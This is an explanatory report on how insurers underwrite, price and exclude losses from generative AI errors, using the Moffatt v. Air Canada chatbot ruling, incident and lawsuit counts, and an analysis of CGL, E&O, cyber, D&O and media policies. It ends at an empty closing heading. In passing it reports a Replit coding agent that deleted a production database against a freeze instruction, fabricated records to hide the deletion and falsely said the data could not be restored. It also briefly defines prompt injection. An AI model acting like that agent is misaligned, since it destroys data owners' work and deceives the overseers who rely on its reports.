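# How insurers underwrite, price and exclude losses from generative AI errors

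## What does it mean to insure an AI error?

Insurance against generative AI errors pays for losses that a business suffers, or owes to someone else, when an AI system gets something wrong. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or speech in response to instructions. Some, called agents, also place orders, move funds and change software. An error here means a false, harmful or unauthorised output or action that causes a loss without an outside attack. The best-known kind is the hallucination, a false or invented output presented as fact. Some of these losses fall under policies that businesses already hold, though few of those policies mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude other losses, and there is now a small market for policies that expressly cover AI errors.

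One much-cited AI error involved very little money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's bereavement page, which the answer linked to, ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the discount and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

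Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also cited its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them.

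The ruling may carry limited legal weight. Business Law Today concedes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley, in a 2024 message on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to a law discussion list, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. A lawyer's commentary, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), treats it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling does not establish that it was generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless uses the case as its example of a reliability failure in an AI agent. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI cover; the co-authors come from insurers, universities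 and AI companies.) The type of technology did not affect Air Canada's liability, but it could determine whether an insurer would pay the claim if the airline's policy excluded losses from generative AI.

### The parties and their losses

Air Canada was the deployer, the business that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. A deployer may rely on a downstream developer, which builds a product on another company's model, and a model provider, which trains and supplies that model. Neither appears in the ruling, and there may have been none. Among the companies that Trout and colleagues list, the law firm Orrick is a deployer, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, is a downstream developer, and Anthropic and OpenAI are model providers. A company can have more than one of these roles.

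Moffatt's overpaid fare was a third-party loss because someone other than the policyholder suffered it and then claimed. A first-party loss is the policyholder's own. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. This is a first-party loss for the business that owned the database, but if that business sues Replit, Replit faces the same loss as a third-party claim. An insurer therefore has to know who the policyholder is before it can classify the loss.

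### Which errors matter

Engineers tend to sort AI failures by cause. Trout and colleagues, for instance, separate reliability failures from cases where a system pursues something its developer or customer didn't intend. Insurance policies are mostly organized by the kind of harm and who suffers it, which suggests sorting AI failures that way instead.

| Error | Example | Who is likely to suffer the loss first |
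|---|---|---|
| False statement | A chatbot misstates the refund rules | A customer who relies on it, or a person whom it defames |
| Wrong action by an agent | A coding agent deletes a live database | The deployer |
| Harmful advice | A voice agent gives a caller bad financial guidance | The person who follows it |
| Infringing output | A model reproduces text still in copyright | The owner of the copyright |
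| Decline in performance | A system that was accurate at launch gets worse over the following months | The deployer, or a customer with a promise of a certain accuracy |

The last of these, which engineers call model drift, differs from the others because there may be no single bad answer and no obvious date of loss. That makes it an awkward fit for a contract that covers events within a fixed period.

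Attacks by outsiders are distinct from AI errors, but the two can overlap. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, and gained access to its database within two hours. Had this caused a loss, it would have looked like an ordinary intrusion. In a prompt injection, however, an outsider plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and the agent may act on them. If it makes a payment that nobody authorised, the event is both an attack and a wrong action by an agent with permission to pay.

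Disputes over training data also fall outside the subject. A publisher that sues a model provider for copying its books to train a model is objecting to something the provider did before any customer used the model. An infringing output, however, arises in use, and a deployer who publishes it can be sued.

### Who can be made to pay

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder is legally obliged to pay, up to the policy limits, so a claim depends first on the legal grounds for liability. Negligence is the broadest ground. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused damage. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and resulting damage. This ground fits chatbot errors well, and the defendant will usually be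 the deployer, because the customer relied on the deployer for the information.

Contract matters most between businesses. A deployer with a bad product can sue the developer for breach of contract, and the developer can try the same against its model provider, but suppliers often cap or disclaim their liability. Contract terms can also make the customer bear losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. If Air Canada had produced its tariff, the tribunal would at least have had to consider it.

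Under product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but need not prove carelessness. Whether software counts as a product was long disputed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles this by extending the definition to software, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, and DataGuidance's *EU* notice adds that recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability also extends to the maker of a defective component, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, which on its face could include a model provider whose model is part of someone else's product. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then offers it again, can also become liable as a manufacturer. Using AI only internally probably does not make a firm a manufacturer, according to Alex Januschewsky's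 *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an Austrian software developer's guide for small businesses.

Two features are a concern for insurers of AI developers. Courts may presume both the defect and the causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and few products seem to fit that description better than a large language model. Makers can also be liable after the sale for faulty updates and missing security updates, for as long as they control the software.

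However, the directive compensates people only for injury (now including psychological injury), damage to property and the loss of privately used data. As ActuIA points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault under the directive for harm to people but not for lost money. Most losses from a wrong quotation or a mistaken payment would be financial, as Moffatt's $650.88 was, and to recover them a European claimant still has to bring a contract claim or prove fault.

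Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. Many states were late. In September the Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. The national laws will also differ in some details. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which would help claimants there.

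A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, but members of the European Parliament have split over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### How insurance works

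Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance, every year, of a $100,000 loss from an AI error. The expected loss per firm is $1,000 a year, but each firm actually loses either nothing or $100,000. Pooled together, the firms would have about ten losses a year, costing roughly $1 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about $315,000, less than a third of the expected cost. For a single firm, the standard deviation is almost ten times the expected cost. Insurers sell this reduction in relative uncertainty, but it depends on the losses being independent, which is doubtful if all 1,000 firms use the same model.

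The premium is the price of joining the pool, and it has to cover expected losses, the insurer's expenses and profit, and the cost of holding capital against a bad year. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder keeps, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit above it, a firm with a $1.4 million loss bears the first $25,000 and the last $375,000. An exclusion removes a cause or kind of loss from the cover. Business deductibles commonly run to thousands of dollars, so Air Canada would almost certainly have paid Moffatt's $812.02 itself, insured or not. Insurance might matter if 50,000 customers received the same wrong answer.

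Moral hazard and adverse selection recur throughout this report. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A firm with generous cover, for example, has less reason to pay staff to check what its chatbot tells people. Insurers use deductibles partly to counter this. Adverse selection arises at the point of sale, when an insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. Two voice agents that give financial advice can look identical on an application form, even if only one has output filters and a human supervisor. The insurer must then charge both firms the same, and careful firms find the price too high and drop out, leaving a riskier pool.

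*Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a 2025 summary by Jia, Eling and Wang from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, describes their survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident, tended to report more interest in insurance. This may reflect adverse selection, but heavy users also have more to insure, and the survey measured interest rather than purchases.

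An insurance policy usually involves several firms. A broker, such as Aon, acts for the buyer and takes the application to an insurer or a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs and sells policies under authority from insurers. The equivalent at Lloyd's of London is a coverholder. The insurer carries the risk and passes part of it to a reinsurer, which insures insurers. An MGA commonly earns commission on the policies it sells while somebody else pays most of the claims, so moral hazard can arise among these firms too. Trout and colleagues partly blame lax underwriting on reinsurers that tolerate it.

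### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance economists often use a checklist from the 1980s by Baruch Berliner to judge whether a risk is insurable. Five of its nine criteria are actuarial: losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to estimate, and neither side should know much more than the other. Two concern the market: the premium should cover the insurer's costs and still be one that buyers will pay, and the limits should be high enough to make the cover worth having. The last two require the cover to be legal and consistent with public policy.

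Jia and colleagues find that the three actuarial criteria generative AI strains most are the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the balance of information. Trout and colleagues offer some direct evidence on the last, citing an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar capability and age and got very different results. They attribute this largely to differences in safeguards, which an insurer would not see without testing.

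Frequency is harder to judge. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built one index of AI incidents and another of AI usage, and found that from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. But the indices combine very different events, and Trout and colleagues themselves call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which matters more to an insurer's capital than a falling rate of minor ones. They say the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so three years of claims data would come from systems that hardly anyone still uses.

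How insurable an AI error is also depends on who wants the cover. There are many thousands of deployers and downstream developers, so an insurer can pool their losses, at least as long as they don't all fail together. According to figures in a report by Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80% of business deployments. Three companies are too few for an insurer to pool, so most of the report leaves model providers aside.

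## What have generative AI errors cost so far?

Where figures have been published, companies have mostly paid small sums for generative AI errors. The far larger sums cited in discussions of AI losses mostly come from something else, such as fraud or disputes over training data, and some are only claims that no court has decided. Insurers can draw on a record of nearly 2,000 incidents and several hundred lawsuits, but very few of these include a figure for the kind of loss that a deployer would want to insure.

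### Sums paid and sums claimed

Several sources cite AI-related losses that did not come from generative AI errors as this report uses the term. In an article for Tufts Now, Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, cites two of the largest sums, Anthropic's copyright settlement and a jury's award over a Tesla crash. S&P Global, a financial data company, cites a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong. Allianz Commercial, the business arm of the German insurer, is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros and thinks such cases could cost the industry about $100 million, according to *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026). Allianz Commercial's examples are accidents involving allegedly defective safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder suits over what executives disclosed about AI.

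| Event | Sum | Status | Generative AI error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's use of pirated books | $1.5 billion | Settlement, 2025 | No, a dispute over training data |
| Fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot | Over $240 million | Jury award, 2025 | No, driving software |
| Vehicle and shareholder claims at Allianz | About $100 million | Estimate for the whole industry | No |
| Deepfake video call in Hong Kong | About $25 million | Lost to a fraudster, 2024 | No, a fraud |
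| Invented citations, *Lacey v. State Farm* | $31,100 | Court order, 2025 | Yes |
| Invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 | Court penalty, 2023 | Yes |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | Part of a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars | Refund, 2025 | Yes |

The best-documented cases are those in which lawyers filed briefs containing fake case law generated by an AI tool. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (2026) describes three of them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in New York, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. A lawyer in Utah had to pay the other side's legal fees, refund the client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. In California, two law firms that had neither disclosed their use of AI nor checked its output had to pay $31,100 towards the opposing insurer's costs.

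These penalties are small compared with what a client could lose if a bad brief ruined a good case. The client would then sue the lawyer, and the claim would go to the lawyer's errors and omissions (E&O) insurer, which covers financial loss caused by professional mistakes. Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that AI claims have begun to appear in this market, and that underwriters say losses are rising as more lawyers adopt AI.

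Deloitte's Australian firm repaid the final instalment of its fee after a university researcher found invented references and an invented quotation from a judge in a report the firm had written for a government department. A refund like that may never become an insurance claim, because once the customer accepts it, neither side has much reason to call an insurer.

Losses caused by agents are harder to price. The Replit coding agent told its user that he couldn't restore the deleted database, but he could, so his loss was probably mostly time. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also cites PocketOS, whose production database an agent destroyed in nine seconds, and argues that the loss depends jointly on what the agent did and where it did it. A command that does almost no damage on a test copy could end a business if the agent runs it on a live system with no backup.

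The most serious suits are over deaths, and in these a claim is easiest to mistake for a cost. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed features to foster psychological dependency. Megan Garcia had already sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of her son in 2024. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Jones (2026) reports in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children* that eight US states then sued OpenAI in October over harms to children. The defendants in all these cases supply the chatbots, so the suits are weak evidence about what an ordinary deployer might owe.

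The amounts claimed in lawsuits may also differ from actual losses. The solar company Wolf River, for example, sued Google for more than $100 million, its own estimate of its loss, over false statements in an AI-written search summary.

### What an incident count measures

Many incident counts start from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI failures and harms that a nonprofit curates from submissions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same reports, so its figures are not an independent count. Gibson gives the MIT figures as 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, increases of 72% and 48%. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* says that reporting is voluntary and that users should treat trends as indicative.

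The AIID's counts are also an imprecise guide to when incidents happened, because some events come to light late or wait for an editor to process them. *AI Incident Roundup* reports that the AIID gave numbers to 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and to 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). That increase of nearly half in nine months partly reflects how fast the editors work.

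A single incident can also include many losses. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), which codes 1,901 incidents from the public databases, follows the AI Incident Database (AIID) in counting a harmful event or ongoing episode, along with any resulting lawsuits, as one incident. A chatbot that gave 50,000 customers the same wrong refund rule would count as one incident.

Many of the incidents in the databases also aren't errors. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates intentional harms, which come from misuse and attacks, from unintentional ones, which come from AI failures and failures of human oversight. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) began with 1,123 AIID incidents that had passed a first screening, then removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, which left 480. The paper describes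 even those as a sample of publicly visible failures, not a census.

A study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits encountered the same mixture. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deepfakes and copyright suits dominate the study's record, while the deployers who make up brokers' client lists barely appear in it. This is probably the most important finding for an insurer, since deployers are the customers whose risks it can pool.

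Deployers probably have more losses than press reports suggest. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues in a report produced with MIT and the AI insurance firm Testudo that deployers carry most of the liability. Courts generally treat AI as the tool of whoever uses it, and suppliers' contracts typically cap what a supplier owes at twelve months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Deployers' losses are probably underreported because they are mundane. A wrong delivery date in a customer-service chat, for example, is less likely to make the news than a deepfake of a politician. Deployers are also harder to identify from press reports. In *Whose Risks Count*, two coders independently named the companies behind each incident. Their agreement scores were 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84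 for deployers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Why the lawsuit counts disagree

Gallagher Re's report with MIT and Testudo counts more than 700 US generative AI lawsuits from 2020 to 2025. Filings grew 59% in 2024, 137% in 2025, and 978% from 2021 to 2025. If these are all growth rates for yearly filings, about half the suits were filed in 2025 and roughly 30 in 2021. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so the 2021 figure suggests that the report defines generative AI broadly.

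Patent infringement made up 11.9% of the cases in Testudo's count, copyright infringement 11.2% and personal injury 10.2%. Personal injury here means privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical harm. Testudo sells cover for AI litigation, so it benefits when the number of suits looks large, but its count may still be accurate.

Other counts cover different sets of cases. A later Gallagher Re report, summarised in *Gallagher Re* (2026), mentions more than 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning. That count covers a wider range of technology than the 700 but excludes suits that have already settled or failed. Allianz counts well over 100 intellectual property suits against AI developers up to the middle of 2026. *The Non-Negotiables and the Non-Fixables* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) puts the number of court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material above 2,000, though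 Anthropic's Claude wrote that document, so the number deserves some caution. Most of those decisions would not appear in a count of AI lawsuits because the disputes were about something else, such as an injury on a flight in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Court opinions are another source, but a narrow one, because many suits end before a judge writes anything. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal opinions about AI with incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Intellectual property accounts for 28.79% of the opinions, while the nearest incident category accounts for 0.20% of the incidents. AI safety problems, failures and limitations, the category closest to generative AI error, make up 26.42% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions.

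The consulting firm J.S. Held sees litigation shifting from how companies build AI systems to how the systems act once in use, according to *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026). If that continues, insurers will learn more about errors from future lawsuit counts than from current ones.

### What insurers see

Gallagher Re also surveyed insurance professionals. One in five said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

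The survey counted professionals, many of whom have a lot of clients, so the result doesn't mean that one business in five had a loss. If each respondent looked after 200 businesses, and those who reported a loss knew of one each, the result would mean a loss at one business in 1,000. Two respondents could also be describing the same event. And "AI-related" is a wide category. Respondents expected claims on employment practices and directors' and officers' liability policies, among others, where the complaint may be about discrimination or a misleading statement to investors.

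The coverage figure is also hard to use. Most business policies have a deductible, so a respondent might reasonably say a loss was not fully covered even though the policy worked as intended. Many of the losses probably arose before insurers began using the newest AI exclusions, which became available in the US in January 2026.

AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in Allianz's own claims data. Yet businesses put AI second in the company's 2026 survey of perceived risks, up from tenth a year earlier. Allianz attributes the gap mainly to how insurers classify claims. They record AI losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims, and most are not set up to track AI's role, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only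 a small part of the total.

Daum may well be right, but nobody can estimate the total losses from claims that weren't labelled as involving AI, and Allianz sells cover to the businesses it is warning. Better labels would help. Allianz proposes four, and only "direct AI loss", where the system's own output or action is the main cause of harm, matches a generative AI error. The others cover losses in which AI was one factor among several, losses in which AI helped a criminal, and losses that grew because a business had come to depend on AI and had no fallback.

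### Incidents per unit of use

A rising number of incidents means little if people are using AI far more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's two indices attempt to correct for this. Incidents that grow 100% a year double, while usage that grows 350% a year multiplies by 4.5, because the growth is added to the original amount. After one year, incidents per unit of use are 2 ÷ 4.5, or 44%, of their starting level. After two years, from 2023 to 2025, they are 0.44 × 0.44, or about 20%, of that level, which is the 80% fall that Trout and colleagues report.

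The result doesn't depend much on which incident count is used. The MIT figures grew about 2.5 times over the same two years, rather than four, and using them would give a fall of nearly 88%. Trout and colleagues also recalculate their ratio leaving out first one and then two of the underlying data series, and their appendix discusses biases in both indices and whether either measures what it should.

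Changes in reporting are the bigger worry. Usage grew about twentyfold over the period and recorded incidents about fourfold, so the whole improvement would disappear if the share of incidents reported had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level. Such a large drop is conceivable. Journalists covered chatbot mistakes in 2023 partly because they were new, and agents now do much of their work inside companies, where outsiders can't see them fail. In 2023, a unit of use was also typically a reply that someone read, but by 2025 it could be one step in a long task that nobody read.

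An insurer can also lose money while the rate of incidents per use falls. If all the growth had come from existing customers, each would have used AI 4.5 times as much every year, and incidents per customer would have doubled. A premium tied to usage would have kept up with the increase in incidents, but a flat annual premium would not.

Trout and colleagues think errors are becoming more severe even as the rate falls, moving from hallucinated refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits and cases about the unauthorised practice of law in 2025 and 2026. In their view, models' abilities are growing faster than their consistency and predictability, so people trust them with work in which mistakes cost more. This is plausible, but they are comparing $812.02 that a tribunal ordered an airline to pay with allegations that courts had mostly not tested. A fourfold rise in the number of incidents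 would also probably make the worst one more serious, even if the typical incident were no more serious than before.

The two trends could cancel out. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80% while the average incident became five times as expensive, the expected loss per unit would be unchanged. The change in incident rate can be roughly estimated from public records, but they contain almost nothing on the change in average cost because so few incidents have a reported loss amount.

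### Losses that leave no trace

Settlements keep some of the most useful figures out of public view. The Character.AI agreements are probably among the best evidence of what a death linked to a chatbot costs a company, but outsiders don't know the amounts. The companies' insurers, if any paid, would know their own share, but competitors can't see their claims files.

Disputes between businesses may be even less visible. When a supplier's AI agent ruins a week of a business's orders, the business will often take a credit on its next invoice. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees and the loss is larger, the business may absorb the rest without suing. Insurers may not learn of the loss either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers cannot see which models their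 customers run or what they use them for.

Some customers don't know themselves whether AI contributed to a loss. Staff use public AI tools without approval, or use AI features built into ordinary software, and Hinton reports that this makes AI's role in a loss hard to trace. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks the same whether a chatbot or an employee produced it.

Other errors go unnoticed. A customer who believes a wrong answer about a refund, and so never applies for one, has lost money without knowing there is anything to complain about. Moffatt, by contrast, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Deloitte's invented references came to light because an academic happened to know the subject. Severe and strange cases also get more publicity than routine ones. An insurer that relied on public cases would therefore probably underestimate how often AI errors happen and overestimate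 what a typical one costs.

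## Do ordinary business policies cover AI errors?

A business policy can cover an AI error without mentioning AI, which is known as silent coverage. Most policies describe a kind of harm or legal claim, so the technology behind the loss often makes no difference. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, gives the example of hiring software. If the software discriminates against applicants, their claim will probably fall under the employer's employment practices policy, even if another company made the software.

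A policyholder first has to show that the loss falls within the insuring agreement, the clause that sets out what the insurer pays for. The insurer can then rely on an exclusion, but in US courts it usually has to prove that the exclusion applies. A loss outside the insuring agreement is therefore not covered, even if the policy has no AI exclusion. Some disagreements about AI cover arise because one side is looking at exclusions and the other at insuring agreements. According to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*, existing policies already cover most AI-related losses because E&O, cyber and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies have no AI exclusions. That is too sweeping, since some insurers now exclude AI from D&O cover. Risk & Insurance also reported Gallagher Re's view that hallucinations and model drift fall outside standard policies, which is mainly a point about insuring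 agreements.

| Policy | What it pays for | AI error that fits | Term that may defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGL | Bodily injury, physical damage, or a listed offence such as libel | A chatbot defames a competitor | Knowledge that the statement was false |
| Professional and technology E&O | Negligence in the services that the policy describes | A consultant's report contains invented references | The definition of services |
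| Cyber | A security failure or data breach, and sometimes an accidental system failure | An agent deletes live data | No unauthorised access |
| D&O | Claims over how executives run the company | Executives overstate what a faulty chatbot can do, and investors sue | Fraud |
| Media liability | Listed wrongs in published content | An AI-written article copies protected text | The definition of content |

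### Wolf River's suit against Google

Air Canada's chatbot cost a customer money by misstating the airline's own rules. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI made false statements about its business. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company sued Google for defamation in state court in March 2025. The claim is for at least $110 million, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

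Google moved the case to federal court, which a defendant can do only within a short period after learning that the case qualifies. Wolf River had earlier sent a settlement letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to a passage from the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In January 2026 a federal judge held that the letter had given Google notice that the case qualified and that Google had therefore moved it too late. The judge returned the case to state court (Mealey's, *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026) without deciding whether Google had defamed Wolf River.

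In July 2026, a court ordered Google to defend a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a month earlier, a Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own words and held it liable for false claims in them. The German ruling doesn't bind a Minnesota court, but whether AI output counts as a company's own words also matters for insurance.

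### General liability

Many insurers use or adapt the commercial general liability (CGL) form published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy forms. One part of the form covers liability for bodily injury and property damage caused by an "occurrence", roughly an accident. Property damage means physical injury to tangible property, or loss of its use, and under the form, electronic data is not tangible property. Moffatt lost only money, so this part would not have covered Air Canada's liability. It also would not cover Replit if a customer sued over a deleted database.

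Another part of the CGL policy covers a list of offences called personal and advertising injury. The list includes libel but not negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada would have had no cover here either. WTW's *Insuring the AI age* (2025), a broker's guide, lists defamation as covered by CGL and financial loss as not covered. CGL doesn't cover financial loss that stands on its own, but it can pay for lost sales that result from a libel, even when the whole loss is financial, as Wolf River's is. If a rival installer's chatbot had told people that Wolf River had settled with the attorney general, the installer's CGL insurer would probably have had to defend the suit. The standard form excludes statements that the policyholder publishes knowing they are false, but an installer that hadn't noticed its chatbot's error would not have known.

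Google would have less coverage under the standard form, which excludes defamation by companies whose business is internet search. A company of Google's size probably negotiates its own wording or bears much of the risk itself, but the exclusion matters to smaller search companies and publishers.

The suits over deaths linked to chatbots do allege bodily injury, so they look like better candidates for CGL coverage. But they raise other problems, some of which SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists as likely disputes. One is whether harm from AI is an "occurrence". Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI designed features to foster dependency, and an insurer could argue that harm resulting from a deliberate design is not an accident. Another is whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation between the chatbot and the death.

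### Errors and omissions

E&O insurance covers claims for financial loss caused by negligent mistakes in the services that the policy describes, so it suits many AI errors. Professional policies might cover legal advice or accountancy, while technology policies usually cover software and related services for customers. A lawyer who files a brief with invented citations is still practising law, so a client's claim fits whether or not AI wrote the brief. According to WTW, however, professional cover assumes human oversight, so it is unclear what happens when an AI system works alone, and an insurer may refuse claims over unsupervised or unapproved use.

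Air Canada's main difficulty would be the definition of services. An airline sells transport, so answering a question about fares on its own website is not obviously a professional service, and the airline wasn't supplying the chatbot to anyone as technology. An insurer might also argue that the $650.88 was part of the fare, and E&O policies commonly exclude refunds of the policyholder's own charges. If an outside developer had built the chatbot and Air Canada had sued it, the developer's technology E&O policy would have been a much better fit.

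Many E&O policies exclude liability that exists only because the policyholder promised something in a contract. If the developer had promised Air Canada that 99% of answers would be right, and the figure fell to 95% as the system drifted, Air Canada would probably have to show negligence as well as a missed target for the developer's insurer to pay.

### Cyber

Cyber policies typically pay when someone gets into a computer system without permission or when personal data leaks. Fenwick considers them the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks, mostly because insurers see AI as a new way to carry out familiar attacks. But neither main case involves an attack, since nobody broke into Air Canada's website and Google's system produced the statements about Wolf River in normal use.

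Errors by agents are harder to classify. The Replit agent already had access to the database, so an insurer could say there was no security failure. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, including mistakes by the people who run the system, and the database's owner would want to argue that an agent's mistake counts too. Coverage would depend on whether the policy's definition of a system failure refers to employees, to operators or only to an unplanned failure.

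Leung, Zhang and colleagues (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026) ask whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. The attacker may never log in, and the agent already has permission to act.

### Directors' and officers', and media liability

D&O insurance protects executives against claims over how they run the company, and usually protects a listed company against claims by its investors. It wouldn't cover Moffatt's claim, but it might pay if Air Canada's chatbot had made the same mistake 50,000 times, the share price had fallen and investors had sued executives for exaggerating how well the chatbot worked. Exaggeration about AI is called "AI-washing", but Leung and colleagues regard it as an old problem, because liability policies have long excluded deliberate misrepresentation. The insurer would therefore be most likely to pay the D&O claim if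 the executives had believed what they said.

Media liability covers listed wrongs in published content, such as defamation, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Of the five policies, it is the closest match for Wolf River's suit. The insurer could still question whether text that software generates anew for each user counts as content, and whether the policyholder published it. A ruling like the Munich court's might help Google here. If the summaries are Google's own words, Google is more likely to lose a defamation suit, but it can also argue more strongly to its insurer that it published them. A publisher that kept repeating a statement after learning it was false would have a harder time getting coverage, since media policies usually exclude knowing falsehoods.

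Air Canada would gain little from media cover, because its chatbot's false statement about the airline's own refund rules was neither defamation nor infringement. None of the five policies clearly covers the best-known chatbot error, and even E&O would apply only under an unusually broad definition of services.

### Coverage disputes in court

*Moffatt* and Wolf River's suit concern liability to the injured party, whereas a coverage dispute is between the policyholder and its insurer. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) names only Google as a defendant, so a ruling for Wolf River wouldn't settle whether any insurer had to pay. SDV Law says courts will likely confront the main coverage questions.

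An earlier case about a different AI product gives some idea of how a court might approach them. In *Citizens Insurance v. Wynndalco* (2023), an Illinois technology company had helped sell Clearview AI's facial recognition app to the Chicago police, and people sued the company under a state privacy law. Its insurer relied on an exclusion for breaches of statutes. The federal appeals court in Chicago found the exclusion ambiguous because, read literally, it would cancel cover that the policy expressly gave. The court resolved the ambiguity in the policyholder's favour and held that the insurer had to defend the suits.

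The complaint in *Wynndalco* concerned the collection and use of faces, not a false output, so the case is not a precedent on generative AI errors. But the rule about ambiguity applies generally, and it helps policyholders when insurers try to apply old exclusions to new technology. It helps less when the loss plainly falls outside the insuring agreement, as a purely financial loss does under the property damage part of a CGL policy.

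### How much coverage is silent?

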